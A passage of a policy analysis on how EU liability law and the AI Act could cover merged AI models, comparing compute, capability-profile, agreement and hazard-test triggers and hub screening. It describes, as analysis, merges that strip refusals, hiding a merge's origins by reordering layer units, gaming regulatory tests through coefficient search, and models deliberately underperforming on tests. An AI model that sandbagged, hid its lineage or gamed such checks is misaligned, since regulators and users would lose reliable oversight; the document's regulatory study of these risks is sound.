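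Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available on the market also becomes a manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg propose that anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act through a substantial modification should count as a new manufacturer under the directive, provided the directive's other conditions are met. The directive defines a substantial modification by reference to product safety law, and they argue that for AI this means the AI Act. Under their proposal, companies would have one concept to follow instead of two.

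Matching the two laws has a weakness for models, because the AI Act's definition of a substantial modification depends on whether the change was foreseen in the system's initial conformity assessment. CERRE notes that general-purpose systems usually have no such assessment, so there is nothing to compare the change with. Matching would also carry any gap in one law into the other. For example, if a merge that uses almost no compute doesn't create a new provider, it wouldn't create a new manufacturer either.

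Hacker and Holweg reject the alternative test in the EU's General Product Safety Regulation in favour of the AI Act's. A change meets the alternative test if the original risk assessment failed to foresee it, it created a different hazard or a greater risk, and someone other than the end user made it. Compute is not a criterion, so a merge that weakened a model's refusals could qualify. The two laws would differ less if regulators adopted Hacker and Holweg's own broader test of a substantial modification, under which risk also counts.

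Their classification of modifications shows how the match would work with several parent models. They treat light fine-tuning on harmless data as generally insubstantial, so the makers of the German and home-repair models would not count as manufacturers. They treat changing a model's weights to get around its safeguards as substantial, so the maker of the low-refusal model could be a manufacturer. The merging party could also be one, because it brought the weakened safeguards into a new model. The firm is the manufacturer of its app in any case.

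The hobbyists would probably not be liable, because the directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable for defects in that software. The customer would therefore most likely claim against the firm, which could try to recover part of the money from others.

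Hacker and Holweg would divide responsibility by asking the original and modified models the same questions. If the original doesn't produce the harmful output at a statistically significant rate, the modification must have caused it, and only the modifier is liable. If both models contributed, the original developer and the modifier may each be liable for the whole loss. When a merge has several parents, an investigator can also test each parent's contribution, because rebuilding the merge takes almost no compute. The investigator sets one parent's coefficient to zero, leaves the others at one-third, and compares the result with the full merge. The figures below are invented to show the method.

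| Model | Dangerous answers per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|
| Base model | 2 |
| German fine-tune | 2 |
| Home-repair fine-tune | 5 |
| Low-refusal fine-tune | 12 |
| Merge of all three | 40 |
| Merge without the German fine-tune | 38 |
| Merge without the home-repair fine-tune | 9 |
| Merge without the low-refusal fine-tune | 6 |

In these results, the German fine-tune made almost no difference, and the danger came mainly from the merging party's choice to combine home-repair knowledge with weaker refusals. Generating 8,000 answers of 512 tokens across all eight models would take about 6.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or three and a half minutes on an A100 at full speed, and judging them would take longer.

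The test identifies what caused the danger but doesn't determine who is at fault. The home-repair fine-tune contributed a great deal to the danger, but its maker published it in good faith, and it rarely gave dangerous answers on its own. If the base model's developer had known that its safeguards were easy to remove, it might share the blame for failing to warn people, even though its model did well.

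Under the directive, someone who modifies a product has a defence if the defect is in a part that the modification didn't affect. This makes sense for a car with new brakes and an old engine. It suits merged models badly, because merging by averaging changes nearly every weight and leaves hardly any part unaffected.

National laws on negligence cover other kinds of harm and can reach people whom the directive doesn't count as manufacturers. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to ask what each party could reasonably have done, given its control over the system. They cite a 2013 German ruling that Google had to act once it knew that its autocomplete was suggesting defamatory search terms. By the same logic, the hub might have to act after a credible warning about the merge, though it wouldn't have to test every upload. They also propose giving companies that host AI models duties similar to those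 of online platforms, such as a system for reporting harmful models.

The directive makes it easier for victims to prove a defect in complex AI products, but under national negligence law they usually have to prove fault, which is harder. The Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have helped them.

### Proving where a merge came from

All of this assumes the investigator knows the parents. A model card can list them, but the *Atlas* study found that fewer than 30% of models on the Hub name a parent. A complete record in the Vienna case needs four cards, one for the merge and one for each of the three fine-tunes. If each card had a 30% chance of naming the model's parents, independently of the others, all four would do so less than 1% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because people who document their own models may prefer well-documented parents.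 The family trees that Laufer and colleagues drew can't fill the gaps, since they rely on the same declarations.

The weights provide better evidence. An investigator can subtract the base model's weights from the merged model's to get the merge's task vector, then compare it with the task vectors of suspected parents. If three task vectors have equal length and point in unrelated directions, their average has a cosine similarity of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with each of them. Two random lists of 16.8 million numbers, the size of one large matrix in the reference model, typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.0005 of zero.

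With the right suspects, the investigator can even recover the recipe by finding the coefficients that minimise

‖τ_merge − (λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + λ₃τ₃)‖²

For an ordinary task-arithmetic merge, the remainder should be close to zero, with any difference due to rounding. A match that close would almost never happen by chance.

The evidence weakens if someone changes the model after merging it. For example, if the user fine-tunes the merge and this adds a change as long as the merge's own task vector but unrelated to it, the similarity with each parent falls from 0.58 to 0.41, which is still easy to detect. A person who wants to hide a merge's origins can weaken the evidence more by reordering the units inside its layers. This leaves the output unchanged, but the investigator would have to match the units before a position-by-position comparison could work.

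Random numbers are also a poor baseline for testing whether one fine-tune descends from another. Fine-tunes of the same base model can resemble each other just because they learned similar things. A threshold that suits random lists would produce false accusations, so a test needs to be calibrated on fine-tunes known not to descend from each other.

If a test for parent models wrongly matched one unrelated model in a thousand, running it on all 2.67 million repositories counted in February 2026 would produce about 2,670 false matches. Limiting the search to models with the same base and shape would remove most of these false matches. The test could also miss real parents. If it found each of three parents 90% of the time, independently, it would find all three only 73% of the time.

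Testing can't identify a parent model that its maker has deleted or never published. Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository for original models, so that investigators have a reliable copy to test. New legislation could presume that the fault lay in an unregistered base model unless its developer showed otherwise. Hacker and Holweg also suggest a voluntary register of modified models. For merges, this register would be most useful if it stored the configuration file and copies of the parents, since the file is of little use without them.

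### Conflicting licences

The licences of the parent models can be as hard to trace as the models themselves. Suppose the German fine-tune has the permissive Apache-2.0 licence, the home-repair model allows only non-commercial use, and the low-refusal model requires derivatives to keep its own terms, which permit commercial use. No single licence satisfies all three, because the merged model would have to carry the home-repair model's non-commercial restriction, and the low-refusal model's terms don't allow new restrictions.

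If the user labels the merged model Apache-2.0, the firm may wrongly think it has permission to sell a product. Such mistakes are likely because derivatives of Google's Gemma models often carry a more permissive licence than Google's terms allow.

The label also affects the AI Act's exemptions. The European Commission denies them to models whose licence forbids commercial use or requires extra permission above a certain number of users. The merging party can't grant rights it doesn't have, so a merge with even one non-commercial parent probably doesn't qualify, whatever licence its model card lists. The merging party could then have to provide the full documentation without realising it.

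Licences could also make merges easier to trace. Under the guidelines, an open-source licence can require derivatives to credit the original authors and carry the same terms. A base developer could therefore ask everyone who publishes a derivative to name all its parent models, and would probably keep its own exemptions. A merging party would only need to add a few lines of text, though the Gemma example suggests that many people would ignore the request.

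## Triggers based on behaviour, capability or risk

A regulator that wants its rules to cover merged models can count compute differently or use another trigger, such as a change in the model's behaviour. Most published proposals were written for fine-tuning and don't discuss merging, so the applications to merges below are original analysis.

### Repairing the compute count

Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning towards an absolute threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, in one run or several. They start from a scaling law in which prediction error falls as compute rises, with an exponent of 0.15. Random variation in the error is about 1%, so they treat a 2% fall as the smallest that clearly shows improvement. That fall requires 14.4% more compute, since 1.144^−0.15 ≈ 0.98, which they round up to 15%. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, fine-tuning on that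 scale would cost about $15 million, so the rule would not affect individuals.

In the earlier example, a 400-billion-parameter base model was trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and two fine-tunes each used another 8 × 10²⁴. Each fine-tune adds 8.9%, which is below 15%, so neither addition counts and both parents stay below the American threshold of 10²⁶. A merge of the two contains 17.8% of additional training. If regulators add up the training from both parents, the merged model reaches 1.06 × 10²⁶ FLOP and crosses the American threshold, but the proposal doesn't address this case. If they count only the compute used for the merge itself, it falls far short of 15%, just as it does of one third.

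Pistillo and Villalobos don't propose using 15% in the EU's relative test as well, and doing so would hardly affect ordinary merges. Even if the parents' fine-tuning counted, someone merging versions of the reference model that each had 1 billion tokens of extra training would need 2,250 parents to reach the threshold, instead of 5,000.

They suggest a larger adjustment for models built by reusing other models, lowering the absolute threshold about tenfold. This would reduce the EU's systemic-risk threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP. They base the tenfold reduction on distillation and two related methods in reinforcement learning, where a new model can sometimes match an existing one with a tenth of the compute. They give no such estimate for merging.

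If the lower threshold applied to merges, and regulators counted shared pre-training once, a merge of three light fine-tunes of the reference model would stay below it at 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. A merge of two ordinary 70-billion-parameter fine-tunes would exceed it at about 6.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, even if the two parents were nearly identical, although neither parent reaches the normal threshold.

The paper also describes a simpler option, under which a reused model falls under the rules whenever the model it learned from exceeds the threshold. Applied to merges, the rules would cover any merged model with at least one regulated parent. A regulator would need to identify only that parent and wouldn't have to add up anything. But the rules would then cover trivial merges of large models and miss every merge whose parents are all below the threshold.

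Hacker and Holweg support another fix, from the AI Office's consultation draft. Someone who modifies a model would become a provider if the compute used for the original training and the modification together exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP for the first time. They support it because it would stop companies from avoiding the rules by splitting training among themselves. Merging is an easy way to recombine split training, so the fix would suit merged models, provided the total includes the compute other people used to train the parent models.

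These repairs don't require anyone to test a model. They take almost no effort if the par models' developers have published their compute figures, but they don't work otherwise. They also miss changes that take little training, such as removing a parent model's refusals.

### Capability profiles

A more direct approach is to measure whether the merged model behaves differently. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) work out how to do this for the AI Act in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published it on 14 October 2025 as one of six studies by outside experts. The experts' work informed the Commission's July guidelines, but the study doesn't represent the Commission's position.

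Its preferred method compares capability profiles, which score a model on four broad abilities: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) explains how to measure these abilities with more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks. A language model follows written instructions to rate how much each question demands of each ability. The evaluator then gives the questions to the model under test, whose score for an ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. The calculation leaves out questions that demand more of some other ability, so that a failure in reasoning, for example, doesn't lower the score for comprehension.

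Llama-3.2-11B-Instruct averaged 2.63 across the abilities, the 90-billion-parameter version 3.63, GPT-4o 3.90 and OpenAI's o1 5.33. A difference of one level is therefore large. Burden and colleagues want to tie the levels to human performance, so that about one person in a thousand could solve a level 3 question, but they admit that checking the top of such a scale directly would require impossibly many volunteers.

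With a profile for the original model, C_o, and one for the altered model, C_a, the study offers two ways to measure the distance between them:

sum of differences = |C_o,1 − C_a,1| + |C_o,2 − C_a,2| + |C_o,3 − C_a,3| + |C_o,4 − C_a,4|

largest difference = the biggest of those four terms

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because it includes every ability and adds up over successive changes. If someone alters a model three times and raises a different ability by 0.4 each time, the sum is 1.2, but the largest difference is still 0.4. This matters for merges because people often merge models that are already merges. However, the sum only helps if the evaluator compares the latest model with the first one. A comparison with the immediate predecessor would show 0.4 every time.

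The study sets no threshold for either measure. It treats the choice of threshold as a policy decision that should also depend on how many models each threshold would cover, which the study had no data on.

### A merge with two parents

The definitions assume one original model, but a merge has at least two. The profiles below are invented, but the base model's scores are close to those of the 11-billion-parameter Llama. The merging party gave the mathematics parent most of the weight.

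| Model | Attention and search | Comprehension and expression | Learning and abstraction | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Mathematics parent | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Writing parent | 2.8 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Merged model | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |

| Merged model compared with | Sum of differences | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics parent | 0.3 | 0.2 |
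| Writing parent | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Base model | 0.9 | 0.7 |

If a regulator set the threshold at 1.0 for the sum, the merge would count as a new model when compared with the writing parent, but not with the mathematics parent or the base model. If the threshold were instead 0.5 for the largest difference, the merge would also count as new when compared with the base model. A merging party free to choose the comparison would choose the mathematics parent, because the merge would not count as new against it under either threshold.

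That might even be the right choice, because if somebody has already assessed the mathematics parent thoroughly, a merge that behaves almost the same way probably needs little further attention. A regulator could therefore count a merge as new only if it was far from every assessed parent. This rule would still count a merge as new if it successfully combined its parents' skills. If the merged model had scored 2.8, 3.2, 2.7 and 3.3, its distance would be 1.0 from the mathematics parent and 1.1 from the writing parent. But most parents on public hubs have never been seriously assessed, so the base model may be the only usable comparison.

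Both measures also treat a loss of ability like a gain. A failed merge that dropped half a level in every ability would be 2.0 away from its parent and count as thoroughly new, although it would be less able to help an attacker. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that removing skills from a model is much easier than adding them, so a threshold on distance alone would probably pick up many damaged models.

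By contrast, a narrow but hazardous gain may have almost no effect on the scores. Suppose 2,000 of the questions test one ability at a level where the model succeeds half the time, and 40 of those concern virology. A merge raises the success rate on the 40 from 40% to 90%. That is 20 more correct answers, or one percentage point of the 2,000. If success normally falls by 30 points from one level to the next, the ability score rises by about 0.03. None of the four abilities is knowledge of a particular subject, so the gain doesn't appear in any other score.

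Pacchiardi and colleagues accept this limitation. They recommend profiles for regulators who care about broad changes, but not for those who want to know whether a model got better at a few specific tasks. They focus on broad changes because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by their breadth. They also recognise that a model's tendencies can change while its capabilities stay the same, and suggest adding a profile of tendencies in future work. That addition is very important for merges. For example, removing the refusals from Ma and colleagues' Qwen model would hardly have changed its capability profile.

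### Answer-by-answer agreement

The study's other method compares two models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions, using a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) developed CAPA in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* to study what happens when one model grades or trains another.

Counting how often two models agree isn't enough, because accurate models agree a lot by chance. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. CAPA therefore measures the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

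CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For each question, the observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. With p₁(o) and p₂(o) as the probabilities that the models give to option o,

observed agreement = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o)

The chance agreement describes two independent models that are right as often as the real ones and spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. If p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer, and every question has k options,

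chance agreement = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (k − 1)

CAPA runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the models agree as much as independent models would. An evaluator who can't see the probabilities can use a simpler version, which assigns a probability of 1 to each model's chosen answer and 0 to the rest.

Suppose the simpler version of CAPA is applied to four-option questions. A merged model and its mathematics parent are each right 70% of the time, and they give the same answer to 80% of the questions. Chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52, so CAPA is 0.28/0.48, or 0.58. The writing parent is right 60% of the time and gives the same answer as the merged model to 62% of the questions. Chance agreement is then 0.46, and CAPA is 0.30. If the regulator treated anything below 0.5 as a new model, whether the merged model counted as new would again depend on which parent it was compared with.

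CAPA can detect a narrow gain if the evaluator chooses the right questions. Suppose the mathematics parent gets 40% of a set of 400 virology questions right, the merge gets 70% right, and they agree on 45%. Chance agreement is 0.34, so CAPA is only 0.17. But in a general test of 16,000 questions that included these 400, a drop in agreement on virology from 80% to 45% would lower overall agreement by less than a percentage point. CAPA also doesn't show which model is more dangerous, because the score would be the same if the parent had got 70% right and the merge 40%.

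The version with probabilities can also give an exact copy of a model the same score as an unrelated model, which is a problem for a legal test. For example, if a model gives 70% probability to the correct answer and 10% to each of three wrong ones on every question, its observed agreement with an exact copy is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. The chance agreement is also 0.52, so the copy scores 0. A regulator would have to compare the merge's score with the score the parent gets against itself, or use the simpler version, in which an exact copy always scores 1.

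Pacchiardi and colleagues think CAPA suits regulators who want to find changes in a particular field. Overall, they prefer profiles, because no practical set of benchmarks could cover everything a general-purpose model does. The two measures can also disagree, since a merged model can have nearly the same profile as its parent but get quite different questions right.

### Predicting change from the recipe

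Testing every altered model takes work, so the study also considers whether the cost or strength of an alteration, the compute it used, or the amount and variety of its data could predict the change in behaviour. The study lists fine-tuning (including distillation), unlearning (removing information from a model), pruning (deleting weights) and quantisation as alterations. Merging isn't on the list, which the study describes as non-exhaustive.

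For quantisation, the study's table marks compute, and every other predictor except strength, as not applicable. This is a judgement about the method, not an experimental result, but it matters for merges because a plain merge also uses no data and almost no compute. A regulator that accepts that compute is the wrong measure for quantisation has little reason to insist on it for merging.

A merge's strength could mean its coefficients, its number of parents or the distance its weights moved. The study's procedure for testing such predictors is to vary them systematically, measure how far the profiles move, and set a threshold only if the predictions are good enough. Trying this on merges would not require a large laboratory. Running all 16,000 questions on 120 merged models, the number in Ma and colleagues' benchmark, would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at 500 tokens per question, or 14 hours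 on an A100 at full speed.

A simple predictor may not work, though, because comparing weights didn't reliably identify failed merges in experiments by Gilestro or unsafe parent models in experiments by Ma and colleagues. A rule based on merge recipes would probably also need some test results from the parent models.

### The triggers for downstream developers

Regulators could also use a trigger that combines several facts about a modification. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, list possible triggers with the advantages and disadvantages of each. They want a trigger to track risk, be easy to measure and hard to game, and not cover too many people. The table applies the main triggers to merges.

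| Trigger | Could someone check it for a merge? | Main problem for merges |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the party making the change | Yes, if its identity is known | Exempts individuals, however dangerous the merge |
| Compute, money or data used | Yes, for the merge itself | Nearly every merge falls below any useful threshold |
| Type of change | Yes, if the uploader declares it | Covers harmless merges too |
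| Gain in capability | Only by testing the finished model | Misses a loss of safeguards |
| Compute or size of the original | Often | Doesn't depend on what changed |
| Original developer's controls on changes | Yes | Covers almost all open models, which anyone can modify |
| Way of releasing the model | Yes | Misses merges that people share privately |

Since no single trigger is enough, Williams and colleagues suggest a combined test that applies only if the original model is already regulated. Anyone who modifies such a model would have duties if they knowingly or intentionally make a significant change to its safeguards, or if they have other reasons to believe that the risk could have become unacceptable. Those reasons include a warning from the original developer, a large gain on tasks used in high-risk fields, and heavy use of compute. They would have to register with the authorities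 and show either that the modification didn't raise the risk to an unacceptable level or that they had dealt with the risk.

This test would cover the merges that worry people most. Someone who adds a parent labelled "uncensored" to a regulated model can hardly claim not to have known about the safeguards, regardless of how much compute the merge used. Whoever merges the models would decide whether the test applied and would need to evaluate the result only if it did, so most hobbyists would pay nothing. For those it did apply to, the duty could be expensive. Williams and colleagues would let a modifier rely on the original developer's safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough for a given use. A merge of two companies' regulated versions might have two safety cases, neither of which covers the combination.

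The rule's weak point is that it depends on what the person merging the models knows. Someone who merges a regulated model with a harmless-looking specialist and never tests the result has no particular reason to believe that anything went wrong. The rule might even discourage testing, since a bad result creates a duty. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring a short refusal test from everyone who publishes a merge of a regulated model. That requirement would still not cover merges of unregulated models, including any that combined hazardous skills from two small specialists.

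Williams and colleagues don't want regulators to impose the combined test yet. They would start with voluntary guidance and duties for original developers, then watch whether modified models cause enough harm to justify further rules. But their comparison with aviation supports testing the finished merge. A company that wants to fit a new wing part to a certified aircraft has to show how the part affects the whole aircraft, even if the part works perfectly by itself.

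### Adding consequence scanning to the compute test

Hacker and Holweg keep the one-third compute threshold but add consequence scanning, in which the modifier considers what could go wrong and who might be affected. The method comes from engineering, where teams rank possible failures by how severe, likely and hard to detect they are. Under this proposal, a modifier becomes a provider if its compute exceeds the threshold or if the scan reveals a major new risk. They accept a high threshold only because the scan can catch risky modifications that fall below it.

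For the merge in the Vienna example, a scan might take an hour and need no graphics card. To find the main risk, the user would only need to list the German, home-repair and low-refusal parent models and ask what could happen if a model that could answer questions about household chemicals stopped refusing dangerous requests. A merge of a German and an Italian fine-tune would normally pass the scan.

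The scan takes place before any testing, so it can only find problems that somebody thinks of. It would probably have missed the problem in Choudhary and colleagues' study, where merging two safety-trained models destroyed one parent's ability to rate harmful prompts. Hacker and Holweg themselves stress that even light fine-tuning can make a model misbehave in unexpected ways. They considered treating every fine-tune as substantial until tests proved otherwise, but judged that too heavy a burden for small companies.

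The proposal would also add a legal tier between full provider duties and none. A substantial modification would require a risk evaluation before release, in proportion to the change. A minor one would require only the scan and some documentation. This would suit merges better than the existing duties on training data. Smaller companies could use templates and codes of conduct. The proposal still relies on the modifier's honesty, and a regulator may never contact a pseudonymous user who skips the scan.

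### Evaluating specific hazards

If the concern is biological or cyber attacks, a trigger can be based on direct measurements of the relevant abilities. Williams and colleagues include a marked gain in capability in high-risk fields among their triggers but do not specify the details. One workable design would have two stages. The merging party or the hub would test the model with a short set of questions after the merge and before release, and specialists would test it more fully only if it scored clearly higher than its parents.

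A fixed score on WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, wouldn't work as the first stage, because a cautious threshold would flag most merges of recent models. Comparing the merged model with its parents avoids this, but the gain has to be large enough to rule out chance. On WMDP's 408 chemistry questions, two models that score around 60% could differ by up to about 7 points by chance if their errors are unrelated. The margin is somewhat smaller for related models, because they make similar errors.

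Comparing scores with the parents also shows only whether a merge has gained knowledge. A merge that knows no more than its parents but no longer refuses the requests they refused would pass, so the first stage needs a refusal test as well. Because WMDP tests only knowledge, a merge could also score no higher than its parents on it and still be the first model in its family that can both find a software flaw and write the program to exploit it.

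### Designation by the Commission

The Commission already has one trigger that doesn't depend on compute. Besides the presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP, Article 51 of the AI Act allows a model to be classified as posing systemic risk if technical tests show high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that it belongs in that class. Pistillo and Villalobos note that the Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators by delegated act. The Joint Research Centre's collection includes separate studies on high-impact capabilities, safety benchmarks and model reach that could support such decisions.

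The Commission could use this power to designate a merge even if nobody knew how much compute went into the parent models. It would have to assess models itself, usually after their release, and the power would place no burden on the merging party until the Commission acted.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If that means the most advanced models at any given time, hardly any merge of public models will qualify. Hacker and Holweg argue for a fixed standard based on the leading models of August 2024, when the Act came into force, because an older model doesn't become safer when a better one appears. Under that standard, merges of the strongest open models released since then could well qualify. On either reading, it would be hard to designate a small specialised model that was dangerous in one field but ordinary in every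 other.

Designation is also slower than merging. The Commission has to hear about a merge, test it and reach a decision, and by then thousands of people may have copies. Designation suits a popular family of merges better than one upload among tens of thousands. It also determines only the model's class, and the duties still fall on a provider, which a merge may not have.

### Testing costs more than merging

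The most common practical objection to all these tests is that they take far more compute than the merge, which is true for the 8-billion-parameter reference model. The table assumes 512 tokens for each refusal answer and 500 tokens for each of the other questions.

| Test of one merged model | FLOP | Multiple of a three-parent merge | Time on an A100 at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 harmful requests | 3.3 × 10¹⁵ | 45,000 | 10 seconds |
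| All WMDP questions | 2.9 × 10¹⁶ | 400,000 | 1.5 minutes |
| Capability profile, 16,000 questions | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 1.8 million | 7 minutes |

But the multiples are so large only because merging takes almost no compute. Even if the hardware ran at a twentieth of its full speed, the three tests together would take about three hours. Models that reason at length before answering take longer to test. At 10,000 tokens per question, the capability profile alone would take over two hours at full speed and perhaps two days in practice. That would be a nuisance for a hobbyist but manageable for a company. Someone who made 50 merges in a weekend would have to test only the ones they published.

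The objection is much stronger for full hazard evaluations. A student can't recruit biologists, and it would be unwise to give every student the questions biologists use to test whether a model can help make a weapon. Williams and colleagues add that if many more people need safety cases, there may not be enough experts to write them or enough regulators to read them properly. Hobbyists could reasonably run the tests in the table, but someone else would have to do the rest.

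### Gaming the tests

Any public test can be gamed, and merging makes this unusually easy because the coefficients can be adjusted in tiny steps. A developer could add the regulator's measure to an evolutionary search and keep the most capable merge whose distance from its parent was just below the threshold. With 300 candidates and a sample of 500 questions for each, the search would take 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about an hour on an A100 at full speed.

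Burden and colleagues worry about small changes near a threshold, about test questions that leak into training data, and about models that deliberately underperform. They recommend replacing questions regularly, rewording them during the test and restricting access to them. These precautions would also work against a search over merges, because a recipe tuned to one set of questions should do less well on another. But a merging party can't test its own model on questions it isn't allowed to see, so secret questions require an outside tester.

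### Screening by model hubs

The hub is the obvious candidate to run the tests, since it already has the file. Williams and colleagues leave the regulation of hubs to future work, so the scheme here is a sketch. Suppose people upload 100 merges of the reference model's size every day and the hub runs all three tests in the table on each. That takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, which a single A100 could handle at full speed, though in practice it would take perhaps a dozen. If the hub tested every language model, it wouldn't need to know which uploads are merges, but it would need several times as much compute.

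The expert follow-up would be harder to pay for. If two of the 100 merges are dangerous, and the tests catch 90% of dangerous models but also flag 5% of harmless ones, the hub gets about seven alerts a day, roughly five of them false, and an expert has to review each one. A hub could withhold flagged files until they are reviewed, which would frustrate the people who uploaded the five harmless models but prevent copies from spreading in the meantime.

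A hub can't screen merges that people make at home and never upload, or that they share on another site. Anyone planning an attack would have good reason to avoid the hub in this way. Screening can therefore protect people who unknowingly download a bad merge, but a hub can do little to stop an attacker from making one, other than restrict access to the most dangerous parent models.

### Testing only merges with flagged parents

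A scheme that needs fewer tests would test a merge only if one of its parents had a warning flag, for example for being uncensored or specialised in offensive hacking. This matches the evidence on refusals, in which an unsafe parent was the best predictor of an unsafe merge. A hub could test each parent once and reuse the result for every merge made from that parent.

The scheme needs a complete list of parents, which most uploaders don't provide. Williams and colleagues describe a possible precedent for requiring one in EU food law, which requires each business to know who supplied a product and who received it next. A hub could similarly refuse to label a model as a merge or rank it until the uploader had named its immediate parents. Uploaders could still leave out a parent they wanted to hide.

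Flags would also spread through merging. If 1% of models are flagged and a merge has 12 independent ancestors, the chance that at least one ancestor is flagged is 1 − 0.99¹² = 11%. With 60 ancestors it is 45%. As merges combine more lineages, a permanent flag would apply to so many models that it no longer saved much testing. A flag should therefore lapse when a merged model passes the relevant tests itself.

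The scheme's more serious gap is that unflagged parents can produce an unsafe merge, as Ma and colleagues' mathematics merges of Mistral showed. If each parent has half of a dangerous set of skills, neither may warrant a flag on its own. A hub could look for such pairs, but it would first have to know which combinations are dangerous.

### Starting duties at wide distribution

Regulators could instead exempt merged models from duties until they reach, say, 10,000 downloads. Very few would reach that number, since most public models attract little attention. The threshold would spare nearly all hobbyists, and the rest would have had some time to find help with testing. It would also suit ordinary harms, such as bad medical advice, because the number of people harmed grows with the number of users.

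However, downloads are a crude measure of use. One download may end up in an app with a million customers, while an automated system may fetch the same file a thousand times. An uploader could also stay below the limit by publishing copies under several names, and other people's quantised versions would have their own counts. The hub would have to add up the downloads of every copy, which would be easier for identical files than for altered ones.

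A distribution threshold applies too late to prevent attacks with mass casualties, because a capable attacker needs only one copy and a model can be downloaded 9,999 times before it reaches a threshold of 10,000. If regulators use such a threshold, they need to pair it with a hazard test at the first upload, when the hub can still keep the file from spreading.
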